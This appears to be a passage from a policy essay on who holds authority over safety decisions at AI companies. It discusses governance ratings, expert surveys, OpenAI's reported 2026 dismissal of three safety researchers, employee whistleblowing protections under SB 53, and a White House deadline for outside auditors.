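The index rests on published documents, press reports, research and a questionnaire that some companies declined to answer, so it rewards disclosure. A trust with the right to elect directors counts in a company's favour whether or not it would ever defy management. In the July 2025 edition, the institute noted that OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserved credit for this, but it would not have helped anyone predict the dismissals of the following year. SaferAI,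 another nonprofit, rates companies' risk management, including who is responsible for risk. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and no company was rated better than "weak".

Surveys of experts give even less direct evidence of how companies make these decisions. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey on 50 proposed practices, sent to 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each proposal. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. Another proposal was that companies should explain publicly how they make high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. Companies still do this only in part.

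A later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 measures, and outside audits before release were again among the most popular. Both surveys record what specialists wanted companies to do, so they are useful mainly as a standard for comparison. Experts had agreed by 2023 that outsiders should examine a model before its release, but METR's most thorough reviews in 2026 came after release.

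### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers made their case in an open letter on 8 October, and the company replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

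The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

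Much of this can be reconciled. Korbak may have had permission to speak to METR and still have passed on something that a policy forbade. The researchers may have followed customs that everybody on their team accepted but a written rule prohibited. Korbak, Wang and Balesni make a similar complaint in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press. An outsider would need the policy, the messages to METR and the terms of METR's work to settle the matter. OpenAI has not been specific about what the three did. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal memo as well as the public statement.

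Whoever is right, the episode shows how a company can influence an outside review without redacting anything. Reviewers depend on employees to explain what a document means and which other documents exist. If those employees don't know what they are allowed to say, they will say less, and METR may never learn what it missed. Korbak and colleagues worried more about this effect on their former coworkers than about losing their own jobs.

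They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. No published rule gives any of these bodies the power to reinstate an employee, but the SSC can require changes to safety procedures, so it could insist on clear rules about what staff may tell an evaluator. Twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman, though he is free to ignore them. They asked him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

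In roughly the same week as the dismissals, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the kind of faults that safety researchers look for. That makes a simple verdict on the company difficult, because its leaders could take evidence from safety staff seriously and still punish some of them over how they handled information.

### What a departure is worth as evidence

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is easier to interpret than the 2026 departures, where the two sides disagree about the basic reason for them. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get enough computing power. Nobody denied the disagreement, and Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

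Leike's complaint was also about a different power, control over resources. He described losing arguments over resources and did not describe trying to stop a launch. Resources determine how much safety staff can find out before anyone asks for their recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a company that gives its safety team too little computing power lowers the team's chance of being informed, and so its real authority, without changing its formal rights. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which is a reason to discount his criticism a little, though he made it before he joined.

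Employees who leave a company are a poor sample of everyone who worked there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a company's 100 safety staff think its leaders override them too readily. Over a year, five of these critics leave (25%), as do four of the other 80 (5%). Critics were 20% of the original staff, but they make up 56% of the leavers and 16% of the 91 who remain. Journalists who interview leavers will therefore overestimate how common discontent was among the original staff, and a survey of those who stay will underestimate it.

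Current and former employees may also be unable to speak. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused anyway. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision, and the company released former employees from the promises. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's earned equity, but the threat could have kept people quiet for years. Even without such a clause, current employees may stay quiet because they have yet to earn some of their shares and the value of those shares depends on the company's reputation.

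Some employees speak out without leaving. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition for slower AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. The petition is better evidence of opinion inside the company than any resignation, because the signatories still had jobs to lose. But it concerned the pace of the whole industry, and Altman had publicly expressed broad agreement, so signing it took less courage than objecting to one of his launches would.

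### Where an employee can take a complaint

Anthropic forbids retaliation against staff who use its anonymous channel to report violations of its safety framework. In the framework's October 2024 version, it also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a release over the objections of every specialist in the company, they would have followed the procedure, and there would be no violation to report.

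California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

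Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors and officers every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general will publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports the state receives.

SB 53 does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people employees may report to, so a researcher who takes a concern to METR may lack the protection the law gives for taking it to the attorney general. This gap matters more as companies invite evaluators inside, because an evaluator is often the outsider best able to understand the concern. The law also does little for an employee whose complaint is about who made a decision, because being overruled is not a violation and most overruled recommendations do not involve a catastrophe.

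### The auditors due by the end of the year

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's account of METR's new access. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check.

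An audit of internal controls usually tests whether a procedure exists and whether staff followed it. At OpenAI, auditors could find out whether SAG made a recommendation before each launch, who approved the launch, and whether that person was Altman or a designee. At Google and Meta, they could identify the people on the unnamed bodies in the companies' frameworks. If the findings became public, they would fill several gaps left by the written rules. But the accord is voluntary, and it is unclear how much the public will see.

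The same audit could easily miss who really holds authority. A file with a favourable recommendation and a signature looks the same whether the safety staff agreed freely, softened their advice to avoid a fight, or changed it after a call from the chief executive. Auditors would have to compare drafts, ask staff in private what they wanted to recommend, and follow up with anyone who had since left. They would also need to know who can cut the safety team's computing budget or dismiss its head. Companies that choose and pay their own auditors have little reason to ask for these checks, so whether they happen depends largely on whether the standards due on 31 January require them.
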